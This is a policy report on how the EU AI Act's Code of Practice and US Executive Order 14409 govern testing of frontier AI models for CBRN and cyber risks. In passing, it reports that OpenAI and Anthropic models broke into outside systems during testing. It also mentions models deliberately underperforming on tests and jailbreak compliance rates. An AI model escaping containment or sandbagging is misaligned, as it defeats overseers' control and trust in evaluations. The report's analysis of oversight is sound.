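After seeing the 2025 results of the Active Site trial, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that a repeat would find a median success rate of only 7% for people using 2026 models, rising to 11% with 2030 models. Their previous forecasts had been too high, so they may have overcorrected. They also lowered their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat found 25% success with models and 5% without, their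 estimate would rise to 0.7%.

In a post of personal views published by METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's co-authors suggests running such trials about twice a year. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated cost of LAB-Bench. Most of the trial's cost was fixed, so adding another model would be fairly cheap. Time is a bigger problem than money, because the trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, while a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were working.

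Under this proposal, companies would keep using quick benchmarks before each release, and the trials would show how far to trust them. If a trial found a serious effect, the company could strengthen its safeguards. The co-author accepts that this works only if the company can at least partly reverse the release. For an open-weight model, the results could still guide later releases and society's other defenses.

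## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to test them, and to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including CBRN risks. Biden's order only required companies to report the tests they chose to run. A Code of Practice from July 2025 details how companies can meet the Act's requirements, and most of the leading American developers have signed it. Companies still run the tests themselves, set their own limits on acceptable risk and release models without asking permission. But since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to inspect models, fine companies and keep a model off the European market.

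### Which models the Act covers

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Under *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also qualifies if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, sometimes after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

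A company could argue endlessly about whether its model is among the most advanced, so the Act presumes that it is if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common way to estimate this number is to multiply the model's parameters by the tokens it trained on (words or parts of words), and then by six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

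That is 3.6 times the EU threshold but only 36% of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's revoked order, so the model would have the full set of duties in Europe but would not have triggered a report in the United States. With the same training text, it would need fewer than about 111 billion parameters to stay below the EU threshold. The estimate covers only the main training run, while the Act counts all the computation used in training, so later stages can push a model over the threshold.

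Computing power is a rough guide to CBRN risk. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, which is one reason the Commission can change the threshold and designate models that fall below it.

Specialized biological models are a bigger gap. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says its guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that produces only DNA or protein sequences doesn't meet that description, even if it could help someone design a pathogen. The EU's rules therefore cover a general-purpose agent but probably not the biological design tool it operates. Biden's order had a separate threshold for biological models, also 10^23 operations.

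### Four duties, and where CBRN appears

Article 55, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
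- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks

Neither this article nor Article 51 mentions weapons. The Act discusses CBRN risks in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose. The European Commission's text of *Recital 110* lists risks that international efforts have identified, including ways a model could lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using CBRN weapons. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties.

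*Recital 114* adds that providers should test a model particularly before first placing it on the market, which means first making it available in the EU. The company's own staff or outsiders can do the testing. The Act therefore requires testing, and CBRN is probably one of the subjects, but it sets no baseline, threshold or minimum standard for the tests.

### The framework and the four fixed risks

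The Code of Practice supplies much of this detail. Its 40-page safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al., *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) applies only to models with systemic risk. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) explains that the Code is meant to help companies comply with the Act while other bodies write formal technical standards. A company that meets such a standard will be legally presumed to comply with the Act, but signing the Code brings no such presumption. According to the chapter, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

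A provider first creates a safety framework much like the ones Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had. The framework sets out when the company will run quick tests during development, which risk levels it recognizes, what safeguards each level requires and who is responsible. The provider must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. This forecast is useful for managing CBRN risks because classifiers and access programs take time to build. The provider reviews the framework at least once a year.

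Next the provider identifies the model's risks. It has some freedom in choosing them, but it must always include four: CBRN, loss of human control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. A provider therefore cannot skip CBRN, even if it considers its model harmless.

The Code's definition of CBRN risk covers accidents as well as attacks, and every stage from designing a weapon to using it. A model can contribute to the risk by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors or by significantly increasing the harm they can do. The second criterion includes help to experts, which most companies address only at a higher threshold. The Code is no clearer than the companies' own documents about what "significantly" means.

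The Code also covers all four domains. OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary policies have no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons, but both companies have signed the Code, which commits them to assessing those risks. That commitment may require little, because the Code treats CBRN as a single risk and does not specify whether each domain needs its own threshold. A company could arguably set one for biology and cover the rest with a short analysis.

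For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how harm might happen and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate". Little is known about how many people would attempt a biological attack, so a label may be more honest than a percentage, but it is also much harder for the AI Office to prove wrong.

### How good the tests have to be

Samwald and colleagues ask for more rigor than most published CBRN tests have shown. Evaluations must measure what they are supposed to measure, reflect how the model would behave in the real world and give similar results when repeated. The chapter lists large enough samples, statistical power (the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size) and graders who don't know which answers came from which group as examples of rigor, not as requirements. A planning trial with 8 to 10 people per group,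 like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, would do badly on sample size and statistical power.

The provider can choose among question sets, agent tasks, red-teaming, trials with human participants and other methods, but must include some open-ended testing to look for capabilities nobody thought to ask about. The list also includes "proxy evaluations for classified materials", one of the few official acknowledgments that testers need a substitute for questions about nuclear weapon design.

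Testers have to elicit at least as much capability from the model as the attackers in the scenario could. They also have to guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. If the scenario includes a skilled group retraining an open-weight model, the testers have to retrain it too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The chapter describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most risks and methods. SecureBio had no more than 15 weekdays between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. That doesn't show that OpenAI broke the Code, because the 20 days are an example and SecureBio was reusing some tests it had already built. But it suggests that the pace of releases is already limiting the time outside testers get. Even 20 business days would be far too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

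### Outside evaluators

As well as testing the model itself, the provider must have qualified outside evaluators evaluate it. They must be financially and operationally independent of the provider and free to reach their own conclusions. The provider must give them suitable access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

There are two exceptions. The first, discussed below, is for models no more dangerous than an earlier one. The second applies when the provider has searched early for an evaluator, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. The provider must then treat the missing evaluation as an added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

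The second exception could matter a lot for CBRN weapons. Few organizations can properly test a model's knowledge of virology, and fewer still have staff with the clearances to judge its answers about nuclear weapons. If the search fails, the Code requires the company to allow a larger margin for error, but not to wait.

Once a model is on the market, the provider also has to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access, again including a version with few safeguards. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This gives evaluators more freedom than METR had when it reviewed gpt-oss. But the company still chooses the evaluators and usually pays for the tests before release, so an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to soften its criticism.

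### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The decision to release depends on risk tiers, which are the Code's version of capability thresholds. For CBRN, the provider must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider then explains how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for tests that fail to bring out the model's full capabilities, later improvements to the model and safeguards that might fail.

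A signatory may continue developing, offering or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The Code doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. One company could accept a model that doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task, another could set its limit at a 10% increase, and both could comply if they justified their choices. The Code also doesn't set a baseline for comparison, so companies can keep using different ones.

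The requirement for measurable tiers makes it somewhat harder to keep thresholds vague. OpenAI could still refuse to tell METR which scores would classify a model as High, but the framework it gives the AI Office must describe and justify its criteria, and the AI Office receives it unredacted.

### Safeguards and security

Safeguards have to withstand deliberate attacks, including jailbreaks and retraining, and suit how the company releases the model. The Code gives examples that also appear in the company cases: filtering training data, refusing harmful requests, monitoring inputs and outputs, and giving vetted users access first. Another example is keeping the weights private at first, which seems an obvious precaution for a model close to a CBRN threshold.

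The provider must also protect unreleased model weights from theft. Its security must at least withstand a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. It must also guard against insiders, including senior researchers and spies who get themselves hired. This looks stricter than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard after the company narrowed it in May 2025.

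A model is exempt from these security rules if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, since there is little reason to protect a model from theft when a better one is available for free. Each release of a strong open-weight model therefore exempts any less capable model from the rules, even if the open-weight model's developer has not signed the Code.

### The Model Report and its deadline

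The provider submits a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office. The report must include the test results, how the testers brought out the model's abilities, how its scores compare with human scores, and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. It must also explain why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation.

This covers most of the STREAM standard's criteria. The random samples are especially useful because a company can't choose flattering ones, as it can for a system card. Officials can read them to see whether a low score came from a lack of knowledge, a refusal or a software fault.

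These are the main deadlines:

| Deadline | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release | Approve the safety framework |
| Within five business days of approving it | Give the AI Office the full framework |
| Before release | Complete the full risk assessment |
| By release | Give the AI Office the Model Report |
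| Up to 15 business days later | Deliver a delayed Model Report, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has an interim version |
| At least every six months | Update the report on its most capable models, with some exceptions |

The 15-day allowance is about as long as Google took to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But under the Code, the AI Office would have had an interim report with Google's justification for the release. The public might have been no better off, because companies have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the Code sets no deadline for it.

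Companies may remove information from the Model Report only if national security law requires it. This should rarely matter for biology, but it could remove nearly everything of interest about nuclear weapons, because American law restricts what the NNSA and Anthropic can share with foreign officials. The AI Office may therefore have to accept Anthropic's nuclear assessment with little more evidence than the public has.

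After release, a provider must submit a first report within 10 days if its model has contributed to a death, or if it has good reason to suspect that the model did. For serious harm to someone's health, the limit is 15 days. An infectious agent could spread widely in that time, so these reports are better suited to learning from an attack than to containing it.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

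The Code lets a company that has thoroughly tested its flagship model avoid repeating all of that work for a smaller, weaker version. The company can treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it compares well with a "safe reference model", which the company judges separately for each risk.

The reference model must have been through the full assessment, with its Model Report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter came out on July 10, 2025. The company must know it well, and have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

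- The company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It scores no higher on all relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the two models, such as weaker safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

If the new model qualifies for CBRN risk, the company doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk and doesn't have to give other researchers free access to study the model after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company also doesn't have to update the report every six months or publish a summary.

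This will rarely help with a new flagship, which normally scores higher than the last one. It is a sensible way to save work on smaller models. One weakness is that models from before July 2025 can serve as references although nobody assessed them under the Code. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are both old enough. The condition on safeguards reduces this problem, since a new model without Opus 4's classifiers could hardly count as similar to it.

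The other weakness is that small gains in ability could add up over successive models, as they can with open-weight releases. The Code lets a company ignore minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and it doesn't expressly forbid using a model that qualified this way as the next reference. Companies are supposed to leave a wide enough margin for uncertainty, but it would be sounder to measure every model against the last one that had an outside evaluation.

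### Who signed and who refused

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies and organizations that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

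Meta is the best-known company that refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission's list of signatories also does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, the Chinese developers whose open-weight models OpenAI compared with gpt-oss.

A provider that doesn't sign the Code still has the same duties, and must show the Commission that it complies by what Article 55 calls "alternative adequate means". It could use its own framework and tests, but would have to persuade officials that they were good enough, and the Code is the obvious benchmark. xAI has to show compliance this way for transparency and copyright.

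So the voluntary Code has some force even over companies that reject it. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, thought the chapter might also shape what people expect of frontier developers outside Europe. The Commission probably has the least leverage over a foreign company that publishes a model's weights, earns little in Europe and has no assets there.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

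For the first year, companies had duties that the Commission could not enforce. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office can now evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the provider complies if the documents the office has requested don't settle the matter. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

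The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets officials ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's employees have. Officials can also make the company switch off logging of their activity. This is valuable for CBRN tests because the AI Office can keep its questions secret and reuse them on the next model without the company having trained on them.

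In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with safety evaluations, with a separate lot for CBRN risks. When the Commission appoints experts, it must consider whether they have worked for any AI provider in the previous 12 months. This is a reasonable check on their independence, but it could complicate appointments in such a small field, because the best-known biological testers have gained much of their experience working for AI companies.

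*Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concern about it. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can negotiate with the provider first, and can make the provider's promises legally binding.

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The fine applies only if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, so a company that tested carefully but reached a mistaken conclusion might owe nothing.

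Negotiation and fines take months, but the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and evidence that, at first look, points to a breach of the Act.

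### Is this a release gate?

Under the Code, a signatory may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The company makes that judgment itself, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do under their own policies. But a company that ignores the Code may have to explain to a regulator how it complied with the Act, whereas ignoring its own voluntary policy would mainly expose it to criticism.

Companies don't need the Commission's approval to release a model. The Commission learns that a powerful model is on the way and sees the company's framework before release, but it usually gets the test results on launch day at the earliest. To stop a dangerous model before release, officials would have to demand information early or hear about a problem from someone inside the company. They would then need signs of a breach; disagreeing with the company about how much CBRN risk is tolerable would not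 be enough.

Prior approval would close this gap, but the AI Office would have to judge each model in days or weeks, using tests that the companies themselves find hard to interpret. The office would probably either delay harmless models or approve nearly everything. Checking later, with the power to fine the company, may be better for now, at least for hosted models. It works badly for open-weight models, which people may download thousands of times before the Commission reads the report.

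The Commission's powers also apply only to the European market, but an epidemic that began elsewhere could spread to Europe. If a company withheld a model from Europe and sold it elsewhere, Europeans would lose its benefits and be only partly protected from its misuse. A Commission order is most useful when it leads a company to improve a model's safeguards everywhere.

### Models from before the rules

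The duties began on August 2, 2025, for new models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers have until August 2, 2027, to bring older models into compliance. The later deadline applies to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This is a small concession for hosted models, because companies replace them quickly and will have withdrawn many of those from early 2025 by the deadline. Old open-weight models stay in circulation regardless of when the developer's report is due. They are also less capable than newer models, so the delay probably adds little CBRN risk.

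### The research exemption and the first investigations

The first test of how the EU enforces its AI rules involves hacking, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies for information.

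Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a defense because both incidents happened during tests, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents at all. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

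The Act's text supports both readings of whether Article 55 applies to unreleased models. If an unreleased model is not a general-purpose model in the Act's sense, it can't be one with systemic risk, and Article 55 doesn't apply to it. Yet Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use. On the first reading, the word "development" would matter only for models that are already on the market or are eventually placed there.

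A company might also place a model on the market without selling it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this can happen when a company builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not for models with systemic risk. A systemic-risk model that employees in Europe use every day could therefore count as placed on the market, but one that ran only in a test environment is much less likely to, even if it got out.

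OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, promising to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act, and a voluntary promise doesn't extend the Act to models it excludes.

The answer matters for CBRN weapons because the most dangerous version of a model usually exists before release, when it has no refusals or filters. Someone could steal it, or an employee could misuse it. If the exemption is broad, the Commission may have no power over how a company protects such a model until it goes on sale.

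There is a good reason for an exemption, however. To find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become, OpenAI had to make a more dangerous version and keep it in-house. Treating every such experiment as a product would discourage the tests the law is meant to encourage. A better rule would let researchers build these models if they keep them contained. The Act does not clearly say this, so its drafters may have to clarify it.

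### Are the available tests good enough?

A duty to use state-of-the-art tests is only as useful as the best tests available. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi et al., 2025) used an AI model to sort almost 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. More than half of the relevant questions were about a model's tendency to make things up. None were about a model evading human oversight, replicating itself or developing AI on its own.

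Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, had been similarly pessimistic about benchmarks in general. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson et al., 2025) reviewed about 100 studies and found recurring problems, such as test answers leaking into training data and tests that don't measure what their names suggest.

The criticism is weaker for biology than for loss of control, because specialists have built benchmarks for this purpose, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and the Code also calls for evidence from other methods. A company that relied on popular general benchmarks to show that its model posed no CBRN risk would not be following the Code.

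But the criticism does apply to the exemption for similarly safe models, which relies on quick benchmarks even though these can't distinguish between models that all score near the top. There are few public tests for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a company could easily find that a new model scores no higher than the old one because it had so few tests to run.

### Too heavy or too loose?

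Meta's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some merit. Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, 20 business days or random samples, and Recital 114 allows testing by company staff or by outsiders. But signing the Code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign can try to comply with the Act in another way, with less certainty that the Commission will agree that it has.

The burden is also modest for the companies it mainly affects. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already testing for biological uplift and publishing reports. The Code lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways and offers them help from the AI Office. xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected the other two, which suggests that safety testing was not its main objection. The burden is more serious for a young company that trains its first model above 10^25 operations, has no biosecurity staff and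 must find outside evaluators when its larger rivals have already booked them.

The opposite complaint, that the duties are too loose, is stronger. The company picks the scenarios, tests, baseline, risk tiers and safety margin, and then decides whether it has passed. GovAI's criticism that companies' methods and baselines differ too much for comparison would still apply if every company fully followed the Code.

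Defenders of the Code can answer that fixed limits would become outdated. If the Code had set a cutoff in July 2025 based on scores on the best virology benchmark of the time, almost every leading model would now exceed it, whether or not the model helped anyone in a laboratory. The Code instead requires each company to explain its limits to the EU's AI Office, which also sees the explanations of all its main competitors. Officials can therefore tell if one company accepts far more CBRN risk than the others, and ask why.

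That answer depends on the AI Office having enough experts to notice problems and the confidence to object to them. It has had its powers for only four months, and its first planned cases are about incidents that the companies disclosed themselves. A disagreement over a biological risk assessment would be harder, because the company would have published a plausible argument that its model was safe and the Commission would have to show what was wrong with it.

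## Executive Order 14409 and voluntary federal testing in 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up voluntary federal testing of the most capable AI models before release, but only of their hacking abilities. The order does not mention CBRN weapons. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides which models the order covers. Nobody has the power under the order to stop a release. Federal testing for biological and chemical risks depends on separate agreements between developers and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. No federal law requires developers to take part in either kind of testing.

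### Biology in Trump's first year

The January 2025 order that replaced Biden's approach contained nothing about CBRN weapons, but it called for an AI action plan within 180 days. Two measures later that year dealt directly with biology.

The first was an order of May 5, 2025, on biological research. It ended federal funding in countries such as China for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful or contagious. It also paused federally funded research of this kind in the United States until officials had written a new policy. The order was about laboratories rather than AI models, but it gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, under which suppliers check each customer and what they order. This matters for uplift because a model can explain a procedure to a novice but can't supply the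 DNA, so screening might stop someone whom a model has already helped.

The administration missed the August 2025 deadline to revise the existing framework, which came from Biden's revoked order. NIST, which houses CAISI, also works on the problem. Its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a program page updated in August 2026, acknowledges that people could cause harm by misusing synthetic DNA, deliberately or not.

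The second measure was the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which contains nearly a hundred federal actions, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a later science program. The plan warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon help people develop CBRN weapons or explosives. It recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of these risks in partnership with developers and with help from agencies that have relevant expertise. It also said that a foreign adversary's models will probably soon be able to do whatever American models can do now, which is a reason to test American models even if their makers are careful.

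The plan was stricter with DNA suppliers than with AI developers. It called for a requirement that institutions with federal research funding buy only from suppliers that screen their orders, backed by enforcement instead of voluntary assurances. For AI models, it recommended partnership. The difference is partly practical, because the government can attach conditions to its own grants, while leading AI companies don't depend on federal research funding. But the plan gave no reason to think that voluntary assurances work better for AI.

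### What CAISI tests and what it publishes

In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute and told the new center to lead unclassified evaluations and concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The department's examples did not include radiological and nuclear weapons, and the NNSA was already testing for those risks in a classified setting.

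Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed on May 5, 2026, to give the government access to unreleased models for national security testing, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026). GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that CAISI leads the evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024, so the new ones brought the total to five developers. Amazon and Meta were not among them.

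CAISI has published much less about biology than this access might suggest. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports that CAISI and its British counterpart tested the model's biological and chemical abilities before release. But CAISI's best-documented biology results are still from late 2024, and those tests covered ordinary research questions and did not measure uplift.

CAISI's September 2025 report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek was far more detailed, but had a different purpose. It compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on coding, hacking, science and mathematics, and tested their resistance to jailbreaks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This result is useful evidence about safeguards, but it doesn't show whether a novice would get further with DeepSeek than with a search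 engine.

Some biological findings are too dangerous to publish, but CAISI could still release the kind of short independent statement that the STREAM standard recommends.

CAISI's independence is also in question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the center, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Closer contact could help a worrying result reach someone able to act on it. It could also let political staff play down a result inconvenient for a company they favored, or exaggerate one about a company they disliked. Such interference is plausible, since the administration had already fought with Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

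### What Section 3 sets up

Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, takes up three pages of the Federal Register, compared with 36 for Biden's order. Most of Order 14409 is about defending government networks and critical infrastructure from hackers. Section 3, which contains the testing provisions, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a benchmark and a framework for using it.

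The benchmark is a classified process "to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". Officials also use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

A test of what a model can do is a better guide to danger than the computing power that Biden's order relied on. But a company can calculate how much computing power it has used, whereas it has to ask the government whether its model meets a secret threshold.

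The framework lets a developer find out whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example.

The government can have access for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to those partners, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the terms. News reports often described the period as a month before public release. If partners get the model some weeks before the public does, the government may have more than a month to study it before anyone can misuse it through an ordinary account.

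In the terms used for company policies, the order sets a capability threshold but no release gate. Whatever the government finds, Section 3 doesn't require a developer to fix a weakness, delay a launch or publish a result. The section ends by ruling out its use to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

### Could a model dangerous only in biology be covered?

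The text gives a little support for reading the order to cover more than cyber threats. Its opening section refers to using the best technology against "any and all threats to our country", and the phrase about setting the threshold doesn't repeat the word "cyber".

The rest of the order suggests otherwise. The benchmark assesses only cyber capability, so a score could not show that a model was dangerous in biology. The officials who make or advise on the decision mostly work on intelligence and computer security. Section 3 does not name the Department of Health and Human Services or the Department of Energy, which includes the NNSA. Homeland Security takes part through CISA, not through the office that wrote its 2024 report on AI and CBRN weapons. The section on criminal enforcement is about people who use AI to break into or damage computers. Federal law already bans biological weapons,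 but the order does not direct prosecutors to prioritize those cases.

The order would almost certainly not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology. This may not matter much for most flagship models, because a general-purpose model that is very good at biology is usually good at hacking too. The government would get access to such a model because of its hacking ability, and could also examine its biology capabilities if the agreement with the developer allowed it. But access under the order is subject to limits on use, so a developer could agree to cyber testing only.

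The gap is wider for specialized models. A biological design tool may be unable to write an exploit, in which case Section 3 would not cover it. A developer could also remove hacking material from a general-purpose model's training data but keep the biology material. That would make the model less useful for hacking and less likely to qualify for federal review, even if it could help someone grow a pathogen.

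Adding "and biological" to Section 3 would only partly solve the problem, because early access does more good in cybersecurity. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, a hospital or bank that gets it a few weeks before the public can use that time to find and patch them. Biology has no equivalent of a quick patch, since a month is too short to develop, test and distribute a vaccine. Defenders who learn that a model can help with one dangerous procedure may also not know which pathogen to prepare for. In biology, an early test is mainly useful for showing whether the developer needs stronger safeguards before release, and the order does not make release conditional on having them.

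### From 90 days to 30

Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days of access and the final version for a month. Companies had argued that the longer period would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

Newsday reported that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico's description of the shorter review as the industry's latest victory against heavier federal oversight. The rest of the order seems to have changed little. Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the signed text was nearly identical to a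 draft Politico had published on May 22.

For cyber tests, a month may be enough, because the government can run many automated tasks in parallel. The cut from 90 days to 30 would matter more if anyone later extended the framework to biology. Thirty days is about as long as the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most tests, and it leaves time for question sets, red-teaming and perhaps a planning trial like Amazon's. The laboratory stage of Active Site's trial with novices took eight weeks, too long for a 30-day window. It would have fitted into 90 days only if the researchers had recruited everyone and equipped the laboratory before the model arrived.

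Companies' concern about delay was reasonable. When several frontier models come out within a few months of each other, a 90-day review could take up much of the time that a model is among the most capable available. Companies that took part would lose that time while competitors that didn't could release immediately, so few might have volunteered for a long review. A compulsory review would remove this disadvantage among American companies, but not between American and foreign ones.

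### A finished framework that the public cannot read

The administration finished the framework around the August 1 deadline. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on August 3 that the tests would measure the hacking capabilities of the most advanced American models. The White House official did not immediately explain what metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. CBS News got no details of the framework's contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

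Cybersecurity was the obvious subject because OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. No comparable incident had drawn attention to biology that week.

Developers met at the White House on August 4 to review the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, and that the White House had no plans to publish the document. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the secrecy "baffling". Forlini's sources described the text under review as a draft, so it was unclear whether the framework was final.

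*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described discontent among smaller AI labs. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) said that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. These developers most need an early warning because they can't recall a model after release, so leaving them out is a poor way to treat them.

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organizations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. They ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have to keep some parts secret, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies,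 and that Congress needed to read it before writing a law. CBS News reported the next day that the White House had still not released the framework.

The coalition is right to distinguish between the tests and the procedure. The test questions have to stay secret, but there is no similar case for hiding how a model comes to be covered, who gets access or what happens after a bad result. Without that information, the public can't check whether officials have included biology in a framework that the order limits to cyber capabilities.

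### Export controls and the limits of "voluntary"

The promise not to require licenses applies only to Section 3. The order expressly preserves agencies' other legal powers, and the administration used one of them within two weeks.

In June the government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market. The Congressional Research Service said the concern was a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Forlini reported that officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the company launched GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

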